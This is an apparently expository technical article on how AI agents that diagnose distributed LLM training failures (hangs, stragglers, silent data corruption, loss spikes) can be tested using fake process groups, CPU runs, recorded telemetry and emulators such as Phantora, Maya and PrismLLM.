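# Testing AI agents on large training-run failures with simulated clusters, recorded telemetry and injected faults

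## What diagnosing a large training run involves

Fault diagnosis in distributed training means finding out why a job spread over many processors has stopped, slowed down or begun to produce wrong numbers. Most of the jobs discussed here train large language models. They occupy thousands of GPUs (the graphics processors that do the arithmetic) and can run for months. Engineers at Meta, Amazon and other companies now hand part of the diagnosis to AI agents, which are language models that can read logs, search code and run commands. Full-sized clusters are scarce and expensive, so testers usually try these agents on imitated or simulated clusters, recordings of past runs, or small real jobs with faults planted in them. How a training job works and how it breaks determine what these substitutes have to reproduce.

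### How a distributed job works

In each training step, the program runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error (the loss), calculates how the loss would change with each parameter (the gradients), and uses an optimizer to update the parameters. A large model and the optimizer's data do not fit in one GPU's memory, so the program is split into many processes that run at once, each normally using one GPU. Each process has a number called its rank, and engineers also call the process itself a rank.

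Ranks exchange results through collectives, which are communication steps that every rank in a group must join. In an all-reduce, for example, each rank supplies an array of numbers and receives the sum of all the arrays. A software object called the process group defines which ranks are in the group and which library they use to communicate. On NVIDIA GPUs, that library is usually NVIDIA's NCCL.

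There are several ways to divide the work, and NVIDIA's *Parallelisms Guide* describes the main ones:

- Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. An all-reduce sums the gradients before every update, so that the copies stay identical.
- Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices of a single layer into pieces, and the ranks must combine partial results inside the layer.
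- Pipeline parallelism places consecutive layers on different GPUs, which pass intermediate results forward and gradients back.
- Expert parallelism applies to models in which a gating network sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. The experts sit on different GPUs, and an all-to-all exchange carries the text to them.

A run can combine these methods, and the number of GPUs it needs is the product of the splits and the number of model copies. NVIDIA's worked example has 32 GPUs, with tensor parallelism of 2, pipeline parallelism of 4 and long input sequences split in 2, which leaves 32 / (2 × 4 × 2) = 2 copies of the model. For a full-scale run, *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, with tensor parallelism of 8, pipeline parallelism of 16 and 128 copies. Each rank belongs to several process groups at once, so a delay in one group soon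 holds up the others.

Most large jobs are synchronous, so a step ends only when the slowest rank has finished, and one stopped rank stops all the others. After a crash, every rank restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, the optimizer and the other state needed to resume. Some newer designs limit how much of the job a failure interrupts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed GPU while the other copies continue training.

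### Five kinds of failure

A fail-stop fault stops a process or a machine completely. For example, the operating system kills a rank that has run out of memory, or a GPU becomes unavailable. The engineer sees an error message, an exit code or a hardware event, which often includes the machine's name. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes around a minute to notice such an explicit failure and 2 to 15 minutes to find its source.

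In a hang, the job stops making progress and writing to its log, but reports no error. The GPUs often still show full utilization, because a GPU waiting inside a collective counts as busy. After a set time, the software raises a watchdog timeout, from which the engineer learns little more than that some collective did not finish.

A straggler keeps working, but too slowly. Every machine has to wait for it, so steps take longer on all of them and step times don't reveal which one is slow. Wan and colleagues found that readings for storage, computation and communication also fall together. Salpekar and colleagues add up the time each GPU spends in collectives and suspect the GPUs with the lowest totals, because a slow GPU joins last and waits the least.

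Silent data corruption is a wrong result that hardware computes without reporting an error. Once an all-reduce has added one bad gradient into the sum, every rank has the corrupted result, and nothing in it shows where the error came from. The symptoms vary. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, observed NaN values (the "not a number" that invalid arithmetic yields), brief spikes in the loss, and lasting drift in the parameters. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also reports that the parameters can drift far from a fault-free run while the loss stays close to normal. In one incident at Meta, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion jumped in value, and Salpekar and colleagues found the faulty host by tracing those parameters to the server that held them.

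The fifth kind, the loss spike, is a sudden rise in training loss, whether or not the loss later recovers. ByteDance's system raises an alarm when the loss increases fivefold. Bad data, a code error, a poorly chosen setting or silent corruption can all cause a spike, so this kind overlaps with the fourth. The five kinds group failures by what the engineer notices first, and only loosely by cause.

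Some software errors do not appear on the list. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for checking that training code computes what it should. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. One loading routine transposed matrices in all 32 experts of a model. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the model was loaded correctly, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks for stable training.

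A symptom also doesn't reliably show whether the fault is in hardware or code. Wan and colleagues traced 21 of 26 hangs in large jobs to infrastructure and 5 to user code. Meta attributes more than 60% of its watchdog timeouts to problems on the CPU side, many of them in software. These figures need not conflict, because the two companies define their categories differently. A process blocked on faulty remote storage, for example, could count as an infrastructure problem at one and a CPU-side problem at the other. But an agent that tended to blame the code might do well on one company's incidents and poorly on the other's.

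### The timeout at all-reduce 812

The Meta figure comes from PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a March 2026 post about a diagnostic tool in PyTorch, the open-source framework that many training programs use. The CPU schedules collectives and the GPU executes them later. A watchdog thread on each rank checks whether the scheduled collectives have completed, and aborts the job if one takes longer than the time limit, ten minutes by default. Flight Recorder keeps a log of recent collectives on every rank. Each entry records the type of collective, the type and size of its data, the call stack that issued it, its sequence number within its process group, and whether it has been scheduled, started or completed. When a collective times out, every rank writes out its log, and a companion program, fr_trace, lines up the logs and lists the mismatches.

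Finding the cause of a mismatch still takes a person who knows the code. *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) explains how Meta gives that work to an agent. Its example is generic, modelled on frequent incidents. A job fails while computing gradients, and the error mentions an all-reduce. Most ranks are waiting at collective number 812.

The agent first groups the ranks by their last recorded progress. Most ranks, Group A, are at collective 812, and a handful, Group B, are still at 811. One rank in Group C has not scheduled a collective recently, and its call stack shows it in a different phase of the step. That rank may be stuck on its CPU, for example while loading data, in which case whatever is blocking the CPU needs to be fixed. Or it may have taken a different path through the code and left the sequence of collectives that the other ranks follow,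 which would require a change to the training program.

Liu and colleagues suppose that the evidence favours the second. The agent traces the records back to the earliest mismatch. All ranks agree up to some step *t*, but in step *t* + 1 Group C never reaches the point where ranks sum their gradients. The agent then reads the function that controls the step and looks for a branch whose condition can differ between ranks. For example, one rank alone may evaluate an early-stopping rule, or may catch an exception and continue. The fix is to make all ranks share the decision. To confirm the diagnosis, the agent proposes two or three probes at the branch, such as an assertion that the decision is the same on every rank. If the diagnosis is right, the job now fails immediately at that line instead of occasionally timing out. Liu and colleagues do not separately explain why Group B stood at 811,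 which a real investigation would need to do.

The error names collective 812 rather than the faulty branch because the watchdog tracks only collectives. PyTorch requires all ranks in a process group to issue matching collectives in the same order. The agent needs to find the first mismatch, but the watchdog reports only a collective on which some rank has waited too long, which may come later. The watchdog also tends to go off on the wrong rank. It tracks only those collectives its own rank has scheduled, and a rank that left the step early never scheduled number 812, so a healthy rank that arrived on time reports the timeout. Even the first mismatch is a consequence of the faulty branch, which is ordinary program code that issues no collective and so has no entry in Flight Recorder.

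Liu and colleagues do not report the agent's success rate, how many timeouts it investigated, or how often an engineer upheld its answer. Meta mentions strong early results in the abstract for its talk on the same work at @Scale, an engineering conference, but gives no figures. The post is good evidence that the procedure makes sense, but it provides very little evidence of how well an agent carries it out.

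### The steps of a diagnosis

A test can separately examine five activities in the example: reading the available evidence, requesting more, forming a hypothesis, intervening, and confirming. Wen and colleagues describe a case at Amazon in which an agent went through most of them. A job on eight nodes, each a server with eight GPUs, ran out of memory in its first backward pass. The records showed that every rank in the last pipeline stage had requested hundreds of gigabytes in a single allocation, but no log line identified the operation. The size suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the input. The agent chose the test that could refute this with the least compute, a single training step on one node, which reproduced the error in about three minutes. It then found the operation in the code and ran a small version on a CPU. The resulting formula for the allocation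 matched all 16 logged requests exactly. The search used about half a node-hour, or four GPU-hours.

Requesting evidence, unlike reading it, may mean collecting data that does not exist yet. PyTorch's *Distributed Debug Server* can query every live rank on demand, but not ranks that have died. Other tools slow the job down, so Wen and colleagues switch on the debug settings only in a separate rerun. An agent has to decide which evidence is worth a slowdown or a rerun.

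Interventions range from mild to disruptive. When real-time checks do not find the cause of a failure, ByteDance's system tests the machines and evicts any that fail. It next restarts the job in case the fault was temporary, then rolls back recent code changes. If the job still fails, the system replays a shortened version of it on subsets of the machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered from 0, corrupts data. The first replay uses six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group 12 to 15 fails. The second forms six new groups by putting every sixth machine together, and the group 1, 7, 13, 19 fails. Machine 13 is the faulty one because it is the only machine in both failing groups.

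Practitioners differ on how far a diagnosis should go. Wang separates detection (deciding that the job is unhealthy) from localization (finding the component to act on). At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues often don't localize the fault before acting. They remove a whole group of suspect machines, resume training and look for the cause afterwards, because idle GPUs cost more than setting aside a few healthy machines. Amazon's agent tries to find the line of code responsible. An answer that satisfies ByteDance's operators could count as a failure at Amazon, so a test has to specify in advance how far the diagnosis must go.

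Confirming the diagnosis is the easiest step to skip. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training stack for newly introduced hardware, treats its agents' final diagnosis as a hypothesis that still needs verification. To confirm a diagnosis, Amazon reruns the failed job with one change and no debugging tools. This works well for faults that recur on every run, but when a fault is intermittent, a rerun may succeed only because the fault did not occur that time. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find machines that were corrupting data.

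### Three families of stand-in

The first family of methods imitates the cluster. Emulation runs the real training program while software imitates some of the hardware or ranks, and simulation uses a model to compute what the job would do. The second family replays telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces) from a past run as if the incident were happening now. Agents already work from such material. AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* supplies written runbooks that an agent follows through job logs and stored metrics. The third family plants faults in real jobs small enough to afford.

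| Family | Which parts are real? | Can the agent act? | Does the tester know the true cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated or simulated cluster | In emulation, the training program and perhaps some GPUs; in simulation, neither at the simulated scale | Yes, where the software can compute the consequences | Yes, for faults the tester sets |
| Recorded telemetry | The evidence, which can come from a full-sized run | It can read and search, but cannot change the run or collect new data | Only as well as the original investigators did |
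| Planted faults in a small job | Program, GPUs and network, at reduced scale | Yes | Yes |

Replay therefore tests how well an agent reads evidence and forms hypotheses, but hardly tests how it intervenes. Every family also has some degree of fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces a measured property of the real system, such as the time per step. Predictive validity is a separate property, which is whether an agent that scores well on the stand-in also does well on a real cluster. A simulator could get step times right to within a few percent and still leave out the exception handler that caused the hang.

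Meta has used the third family to test a conventional diagnostic program. The program traces which collectives are waiting for which others, then does the same for GPUs, until it finds the ranks that hold up the rest. Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 hangs in dozens of jobs, so they knew which server they had tampered with each time. The program named the right server in 97.8% of cases. That figure covers only hangs in jobs of hundreds of GPUs, and the program only had to name the server, whereas Liu and colleagues ask more of their agent.

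## Running distributed training code with the communication faked

The cheapest substitutes for a cluster keep the training program and imitate only the other ranks. PyTorch offers three ways to do this. A fake process group runs one rank alone, and its collectives do nothing. LocalTensor does the work of every rank inside a single process. Several ordinary CPU processes can also exchange data through Gloo, a communication library that needs no GPU. None of the three can predict a job's speed, but they all execute at least part of the program's logic, which is where many training failures originate.

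One bug is enough to show how they differ. Suppose a job has four ranks, numbered 0 to 3, and each of them repeats this step:

```
loss.backward()              # compute this rank's gradients
if loss > limit: return      # skip a bad batch
dist.all_reduce(gradients)   # sum the gradients over all ranks
optimizer.step()             # update the parameters
```

Every rank has its own batch, so the condition on the second line can be true on rank 2 alone. If it is, rank 2 leaves the step early and never joins the all-reduce that the other three ranks have entered. Meta's agent looks for this kind of mistake when it investigates a watchdog timeout.

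### A single rank in a fake process group

The fake group, defined in PyTorch's *fake_pg.py*, lets a tester start one process with any rank number and job size, without starting any others. Collectives move no data, and a comment in the source code warns that they will all give wrong results. If the four gradients in the example are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the all-reduce should return 10, but a process running as rank 0 has only the 1 and cannot get the rest.

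A hang requires one rank to wait for another, so a fake collective cannot hang. The example looks healthy whether it runs as rank 0 or rank 2. As rank 0, it passes the condition, gets through the all-reduce and updates its parameters, and as rank 2, it returns early and moves on to the next batch.

Ray, a framework for running Python programs on many machines, has a debugging mode called local mode with the same limitation. In an ordinary Ray training job, every worker must call a reporting function the same number of times, and a worker that skips a call leaves the others waiting. In local mode, a skipped call has no symptom. According to Ray's *Local Mode*, the reporting function doesn't synchronize workers in this mode, and an explicit barrier does nothing.

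A tester could still find the early return with a fake group by running the example four times, once as each rank, and comparing the lists of collectives issued. This would extend the approach in PyTorch's *test_comm_mode.py*, which starts a fake group as rank 1 of 2 and counts the collectives that the program issues. Ranks 0, 1 and 3 would each show an all-reduce that is missing from rank 2's list. This should work for the first step, but it becomes unreliable afterwards because the first update uses wrong gradients. From the second step on, the losses differ from those of the real job, and the condition for the early return may be true on other ranks or on none. Even in the first step, the program could take the wrong branch if the choice depends on the result of a collective.

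### Dry runs in TorchTitan

PyTorch's *torchtitan* is an open-source platform for training large language models, with support for models up to Llama 3.1 405B. In November 2025, Chien-Chin Huang, whose GitHub name is fegin, added a dry run built on fake process groups (fegin, 2025). The change gave TorchTitan three communication modes: "default" for a normal job, "fake_backend" and "local_tensor". A dry run starts one process, which the program treats as one of N ranks. The program then reads its configuration, arranges the N ranks in a grid with one dimension per kind of parallelism, and splits up the model. According to Huang, the main benefit for ordinary users is catching configuration errors before they launch a large job.

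Huawei (2026) adapted the launch script of TorchTitan version 0.2.2 to its own accelerators. The adapted script accepts only one special mode, "fake_backend", in which it starts a single Python process, trains for one step and needs no accelerator.

During the review of the TorchTitan change, another developer raised an extreme case of the early return, where rank 0 returns immediately while rank 1 runs a loop 10,000 times. A colleague answered that the fake backend follows the path of one chosen rank, often rank 0. If that rank exits early, the run ends and the other paths go untested.

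PyTorch also has fake tensors, which are separate from fake process groups. They are arrays with a shape and a data type but no numbers in them. Using them would make a dry run faster by skipping the arithmetic, but a program can't evaluate a condition such as `loss > limit` when the loss has no value. fegin left them out for this reason, so TorchTitan's dry run does the real calculations for its one rank.

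A program can also complete a dry run with an error in how it splits its arrays. Suppose tensor parallelism divides a calculation between two ranks, which get partial results of 3 and 4 that must be added to give 7. If the programmer forgets the addition, each rank still has an array of the right shape, so nothing crashes. *SPMD types in TorchTitan* (Pawakapan, 2026) describes a checker for such mistakes. SPMD stands for "single program, multiple data", meaning that all ranks run the same code on different data. The programmer labels arrays, for example as replicated (the same on every rank) or partial (still to be summed), and the checker tests whether each operation and collective has inputs of a suitable type. In the example, the array would still be labeled "partial" where the code declares a complete result, and the checker should report the mismatch.

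The labels don't depend on the other ranks' data, so this check works with a fake process group on one device. By August 2026 the type system was TorchTitan's default for all forms of parallelism except pipeline parallelism, although the checking is optional and developers switch it off for production runs. An agent could use the check to find a missing sum without using a cluster. It probably wouldn't help with the early return, because the checker examines only the path its one process takes.

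### All ranks in one process

A LocalTensor is an array that contains a separate piece for each rank. PyTorch's *LocalTensor Tutorial* (2026) explains that an ordinary operation applies to each piece in turn, and a collective combines the pieces as a real one would. In one of the tutorial's examples, three ranks hold arrays whose first elements are 1, 5 and 9, and after an all-reduce those elements are all 15. A developer can inspect any rank's piece directly. Another example arranges 24 ranks in a 2 × 3 × 4 grid for pipeline, data and tensor parallelism, all on a CPU. PyTorch describes the overhead as significant and recommends LocalTensor only for testing. One process does the arithmetic and holds the data for every rank, so computation and memory use grow with the size of the imitated job.

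This design cannot reproduce the early return, which makes one rank skip an all-reduce. A Python `if` statement takes one branch per process, and all four ranks share a process here, so either all of them skip the all-reduce or none does. In the TorchTitan review, a developer who was asked about such cases was unsure what LocalTensor would do if some ranks branched off. Another replied that specially annotated sections of code may differ between ranks for a while, as long as the ranks follow the same program overall. The tutorial adds that a function wrapped in this way cannot contain a collective, so annotating the code cannot reproduce this bug either.

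LocalTensor does better with a similar bug, in which every rank skips the all-reduce. On a real cluster this job wouldn't hang, but each copy of the model would update itself with its own gradients, and the copies would drift apart. In LocalTensor, the four gradients would still be 1, 2, 3 and 4 when they should all be 10. A function called `reconcile`, which requires all the pieces to be identical, would then expose the error. A fake group could not expose it, because its sums are wrong even when the program is right.

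For TorchTitan, fegin wanted LocalTensor for lightweight tests that run one step and check the output. Without it, tests of the various kinds of parallelism had to queue for a machine with H100 GPUs. LocalTensor can also check the grid from all ranks, while the fake group checks it from only one. When TorchTitan adopted the mode, however, runs using it still stopped before actual training because LocalTensor did not support resizing arrays.

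### Several real processes on CPUs

PyTorch has four built-in communication backends, and Gloo is the usual one for CPUs. With Gloo, each rank is a separate process that runs its own copy of the program and really waits for the others. An older forum thread, *Testing Distributed PyTorch code on a single GPU*, recommends Gloo for testing collectives and data parallelism. Splitting one GPU into several for an NCCL test was not an option, because the partitions on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs cannot communicate with each other.

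Ray's *Debug failures and hangs* recommends this kind of test as a first step, with two CPU workers for any problem that involves more than one rank. It advises coding agents to start with one or two CPU workers, so that each attempt takes seconds, and to set short time limits. Ray's default limit for a blocked collective is 30 minutes, and an agent needs a hanging job to end sooner, with an error message it can read.

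PyTorch matches collectives by their order, so the effect of the early return now depends on what rank 2 does next. If rank 2 stays alive but issues no more collectives, perhaps because it is saving a final checkpoint, the other ranks wait until they time out, as they would on a cluster. If rank 2's process ends, the others may get a connection error instead. Ray's guidance is to look first at the rank that failed first, because such errors on the other ranks are rarely the root cause.

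The example would produce the third outcome, which is the least obvious, because rank 2 skips only one batch and then continues. Suppose the job has 100 steps and rank 2 returns early in step 40. Its next all-reduce comes from step 41 but is the 40th it has issued, so it pairs with the other ranks' all-reduce from step 40. The arrays are the same size, so the collective completes. From then on, the job adds up gradients from different steps. It hangs only at the end, when rank 2 has finished after 99 all-reduces and the other ranks are waiting in their 100th.

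Setting TORCH_DISTRIBUTED_DEBUG=DETAIL makes PyTorch check that all ranks call the same collective with the same shapes. This would catch the bug if rank 2's next collective differed in type or size from the one the other ranks were calling, but here they match, so the check would probably pass. Flight Recorder's sequence numbers would also match, and the first missing entry would be the 100th, sixty steps after the mistake. Someone who planted this bug to test an agent on hangs would instead be testing it on silently wrong gradients that end in a misleading hang. Running the faulty job on CPUs before scoring any agent on it would reveal this without using any GPU-hours.

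### Flight Recorder without NCCL

An agent that investigates a hang on CPUs should ideally have the same evidence that an engineer would use on a large cluster job. PyTorch's *Debugging Hangs with Flight Recorder Using TorchComms and Debug Server* shows that much of it is available with Gloo. In its example, two ranks complete three all-reduces and a broadcast. Rank 1 then sleeps while rank 0 starts another all-reduce and times out after 15 seconds. The analysis program reports that rank 1 is missing from collective number 4, counting from 0, and a separate dump of the call stacks shows rank 1 at the sleep command.

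The recorder in this tutorial belongs to TorchComms, a library that wraps PyTorch's communication backends. It is less clear whether the recorder built into PyTorch covers Gloo. In version 2.6, PyTorch's *FlightRecorder.cpp* still made the recorder's code conditional on NCCL, with a note to make it device-independent. *Distributed Debug Server* later listed Flight Recorder analysis "for CPU and NCCL" among tools finished or in progress. A two-rank hang like the one above would be a good first test of whether the built-in recorder works on CPUs.

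Even with the TorchComms recorder, the records differ from those of an NCCL job in ways that could affect an agent. In the output that PyTorch prints, every collective has the state "scheduled", including the four that finished, so the state doesn't show which one is stuck. The entries are labelled "nccl:all_reduce" although Gloo ran the collectives. The final error is a receive timeout, with no mention of the NCCL watchdog. The printed script also needs editing to run on a machine without GPUs, because it places its data on a GPU even when the user selects the CPU.

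### Which diagnoses need a cluster

For errors in the program, the method matters more than the amount of hardware. The outcomes below are based partly on the documentation and partly on reasoning about how each method works.

| Error | Fake process group | LocalTensor | CPU processes with Gloo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid parallelism settings | Error during setup | Error during setup | Error during setup |
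| Array shapes that differ between ranks | Not visible in a single run | Visible in the pieces | Reported by the debug setting |
| A sum missing on every rank | Visible only with type checking | Pieces differ | Copies differ, without a hang |
| A collective missing on one rank | Visible only by comparing runs | Cannot be expressed | Timeout, connection error or wrong sums |

An agent can therefore practise on configuration errors, sharding errors, shape mismatches and mismatched collectives with almost no hardware. Reading the logs is easier in these tests than in the real task, because an agent can read every log in full with two or four ranks, whereas it must choose which to open in a job on 16,384 GPUs. The fake group can imitate a job of that size, but it produces only one rank's log at a time.

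Running training code with faked communication can't reproduce real faults in timing, the network, GPU memory or hardware. A fake collective takes no time, and the speed of Gloo between CPU processes is a poor guide to the speed of NCCL on a cluster's network. A tester can create a straggler by making one CPU process sleep, but the tester chooses the length of the delay. TorchTitan has a script that estimates how much memory a sharded model needs without creating the model. The estimate may reveal a shortage, but the script doesn't produce the failed allocation that an agent would have to investigate. Emulators that also imitate timing and memory cover some of these faults.

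## Emulators that reproduce the timing and memory of a large job

An emulator can reproduce a slow step or an out-of-memory error only if it tracks how long each operation takes and how much GPU memory it uses. Three recent emulators do this while running the real training program. Phantora uses one GPU, Maya uses none during the emulation, and PrismLLM uses at least two GPU servers. Their developers built them mainly to estimate and tune the speed of training jobs. None of the three papers tests a diagnostic agent, so readers have to judge the emulators' value for such tests from how they work.

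Phantora and Maya rely on how a training program divides work between the CPU and the GPU. Python code on the CPU determines the next operation and sends the arithmetic to the GPU as kernels, which are functions that run there. On NVIDIA hardware, these requests pass through a software layer called CUDA. Because the CPU code rarely reads the results, an emulator can intercept the requests and skip the arithmetic, and the program will still issue almost the same requests in the same order as on a cluster.

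### Phantora: one GPU and a clock that can go back

*Phantora* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the training framework in containers, which are isolated environments on one machine. Each container imitates a GPU server, and each rank is a real process with its own virtual clock. Phantora replaces the CUDA runtime and NCCL with versions that accept the program's requests without carrying them out. For example, a request for GPU memory only adds to a running total, and returns an out-of-memory error if the total would exceed the capacity the user has set.

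The first time a rank requests a kernel, Phantora runs it on the real GPU and stores the time it took. It reuses that time for any later request for the same operation on arrays of the same shape. In a four-rank data-parallel job, all ranks do the same matrix multiplications, so only the first request for each one occupies the GPU.

A network simulator calculates communication times. Once every rank in the group has joined a collective, the simulator divides the bandwidth of each link fairly among the transfers that cross it. When a rank's program waits for the GPU to finish, the simulator calculates the completion time and moves the rank's clock forward to it.

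The ranks run at their own pace, so Phantora's simulator can receive events in the wrong order. Suppose rank 0 sends 10 GB at time 0 over a link that carries 10 GB per second. The simulator calculates that the transfer will end at 1 second. Then rank 1 reports a 10 GB transfer over the same link, starting at 0.5 seconds. Phantora goes back to 0.5 seconds, when 5 GB of the first transfer remained, and gives each transfer half of the link. The first now ends at 1.5 seconds and the second at 2 seconds. Phantora also corrects the times of all later operations that depended on the first transfer.

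This works as long as the duration of an operation doesn't affect which operation the program issues next. A program that reads the clock could violate this condition. According to *Phantora* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, the simulator therefore waits until all ranks have passed a given time before it reports that time to the program.

Qin and colleagues compared Phantora's estimates with published speeds for TorchTitan on up to 128 GPUs and found an average error of 2.9% and a maximum of 8.5%. Against measurements on their own four H200 GPUs, the average error was 3.7% and the maximum 5.3%. One step of a Llama 3 8B job on 128 GPUs took about 15 seconds to simulate. In another test, on 32 CPU cores, simulating a step took a minute for a job of around 240 GPUs, and beyond about 100 GPUs the time grew in proportion to the size of the job. Phantora is therefore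 quick enough for an agent to try many changes on a job of a few hundred GPUs, but the jobs in these tests were far smaller than one with 16,384 GPUs.

The memory estimates were also accurate in a small test of an actual failure. In the 2025 version, Qin and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on RTX 3090 GPUs, which have 24 GB of memory. The real and simulated jobs both ran out of memory at a batch size of 4, with 22 to 23 GB in use.

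### Maya: no GPU during the run

*MAYA* (Yarlagadda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) runs a program without a GPU. Its library loads ahead of NVIDIA's and handles the calls meant for it. When the program requests a kernel, Maya records the type of operation and the shapes of its arrays, then returns immediately. It also measures how long the CPU takes between calls and tracks how much memory the program has reserved.

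The emulated ranks exchange no data and don't wait for each other. Maya matches their collectives afterwards, by group and sequence number, and merges the records into one trace of the whole job. Machine-learning models then predict how long each kernel would take, and a simulator replays the trace, holding each rank at a collective until the others arrive. The prediction models need benchmark data from the same type of GPU, and the collectives need either measurements from the target cluster or a separate network simulator.

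Many ranks in a large job do identical work, so Maya saves time by comparing their sequences of operations during the first step and shutting down the duplicates. A 64-GPU job that combines 8-way tensor parallelism with 8-way data parallelism needs only one emulated rank. In a 64-GPU test, this reduced Maya's running time from about two hours to seven minutes. For a job on 16,000 GPUs, the developers specified the distinct ranks in advance, and Maya finished in 25 minutes with only eight emulated ranks.

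Removing duplicate ranks is risky when testing fault diagnosis, because a fault often makes one rank behave differently from its peers. Maya should keep a rank that differs in the first step, but if the difference first appears in, say, step 40, Maya may already have shut that rank down, and the merged trace would show a copy of a healthy rank instead.

Yarlagadda and colleagues' claimed error of below 5% describes typical cases better than the worst ones. For an image model on eight GPUs, they report errors below 5% for just over half of the configurations. Their results for 64 H100 GPUs are inconsistent. About 90% of configurations are within 1% of the measured time according to the text, but within 10% according to a chart caption. They did not check the 16,000-GPU prediction against real hardware.

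### What junk values rule out

Phantora's simulated GPU memory contains no meaningful numbers. The training log looks normal except for the loss, which was 0.0000 at every step in the 2025 version. Some ordinary code fails on such values. In Megatron, a framework for training large models, gradient clipping (which limits the size of an update) takes a square root that may be invalid, so users have to turn it off. DeepSpeed, another framework, tests its NCCL connection at startup, and Qin and colleagues had to disable that test.

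Phantora and Maya don't compute tensor values, so an agent can't use them to investigate a loss spike or silent data corruption. Phantora also can't reproduce differences in load between experts, because the gating network's choices depend on those values. It assumes that every expert receives the same amount of text, so a job in which one overloaded expert exhausts its GPU's memory would appear healthy.

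The early return from the previous section becomes unpredictable, because rank 2's decision to skip a batch depends on its loss. A tester could avoid this by basing the condition on values available on the CPU, such as the rank and step number. If rank 2 then stopped issuing collectives, the other ranks in Phantora should wait for it, as they would on a cluster. In Maya they would run to the end, because its emulated ranks never wait. The missing collective would show up only when Maya merged the records or ran the simulation, and by then an agent would have no stuck process to inspect.

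### PrismLLM: real ranks with recorded partners

PrismLLM, described in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Xi, Lao and colleagues, May 2026), keeps real GPUs and real communication for a few ranks. Xi, Lao and colleagues observe that engineers usually inspect only a handful of ranks, while the others just have to take part. Recordings can replace those other ranks, but making the recordings would normally require the full cluster.

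PrismLLM avoids this by swapping ranks on and off the available GPUs. With four GPUs, it runs four ranks until they reach a collective whose other members are not running. It saves the ranks' inputs to the collective and the GPU state, then loads four other ranks. Once it has the inputs from every member, it performs the collective on a CPU, and the waiting ranks can later resume with the correct result. This produces an execution graph, which lists each rank's computations and communications and what each must wait for. Because the ranks compute with actual values, they take the same branches as in the full job.

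Swapping is slow, since saving and restoring the memory of one 80 GB GPU can take more than two minutes, and storing the contents of 128 such GPUs takes about 10 TB. Xi and colleagues therefore let users supply the data that ranks would otherwise exchange, so that each rank can run without waiting for the others. A job with 1,024 ranks then takes 256 rounds on four GPUs, or fewer if PrismLLM records only one of several identical data-parallel copies.

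Their own experiments used invented data for some of the exchanges. For example, a startup message always reported success, and other ranks appeared to send no text to a rank's experts. This is reasonable for measuring speed, but it brings back part of the problem with junk values, because the program may take the wrong branch when the choice depends on invented data.

The first recording gives the order of operations but not their duration, because the swapping distorts the timing. PrismLLM measures how long the operations take in a second pass, one slice of the job at a time. With 16 GPUs, ranks 0 to 7 first run the real program on eight of them, called sandbox GPUs. The other eight, called assistant GPUs, stand in for all the remaining ranks. Ranks 8 to 15 run next, and so on until every rank has run the real program once.

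Timings from different slices don't line up at first, so a rank in one slice may seem to receive data before a rank in another has sent it. PrismLLM moves the receive to after the send and carries the delay through all the operations that depend on the receive. In one test, the estimated step time was 5.13 seconds without this calibration and 5.7 seconds with it, a difference of 10%.

The tester chooses which ranks to run for real. The recorded ranks do no calculations. They wait for as long as the recording indicates and then join the communication. PrismLLM creates only the recorded ranks that exchange data directly with a real one. In a test with 2,000 recorded ranks, this reduced the number of NCCL groups from 8,617 to 82.

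The missing ranks must still contribute to each sum. Suppose ranks 0 to 3 have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only ranks 2 and 3 are real. In a ring all-reduce, each rank adds its number to a partial sum and passes it on. The recorded neighbour ahead of rank 2 sends it 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. Rank 2 adds 3 and rank 3 adds 4, which gives 10, as in the full job.

PrismLLM's method would hide most silent data corruption. A ring all-reduce splits the gradients into one chunk per rank, and each rank completes the sum for one chunk. PrismLLM does real addition only for the chunks that real ranks complete, and the recorded neighbours supply finished values for the rest. If just one of 1,000 ranks were real and it computed bad gradients, its errors would reach the sum for only one of the 1,000 chunks.

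### PrismLLM's accuracy and its rivals'

Xi and colleagues tested PrismLLM on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs. They trained three mixture-of-experts models with between 235 billion and one trillion parameters on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs, dividing the work in two different ways for each model. PrismLLM's estimates of step time were off by 0.58% on average and by 1.98% at most. Its error in peak memory was below 0.01%, and it reproduced the out-of-memory errors from the real jobs. Its memory estimates also stayed accurate when the load on the experts was uneven, a condition they created by overwriting the gating network's output.

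PrismLLM's step-time estimates were slightly less accurate in a separate test of training options. When the job kept its optimizer data in CPU memory, PrismLLM estimated 11.61 seconds for a step that took 11.98 seconds on average, an error of 3%.

The PrismLLM paper also measured two competing systems, Phantora and SimAI, and both did much worse than PrismLLM. SimAI is a simulator that generates its workload from an imitation of the training framework.

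| System | Who measured it | Largest job compared | Error in speed or step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantora | Qin and colleagues (its developers) | 128 GPUs | 2.9% on average, 8.5% at most |
| Phantora | Xi and colleagues | 32 GPUs | 12% typically, 64% with short inputs |
| Maya | Yarlagadda and colleagues (its developers) | 64 GPUs | Below 5%, according to the developers |
| PrismLLM | Xi and colleagues (its developers) | 2,048 GPUs | 0.58% on average, 1.98% at most |
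| SimAI | Xi and colleagues | 2,048 GPUs | 77.2% on average |

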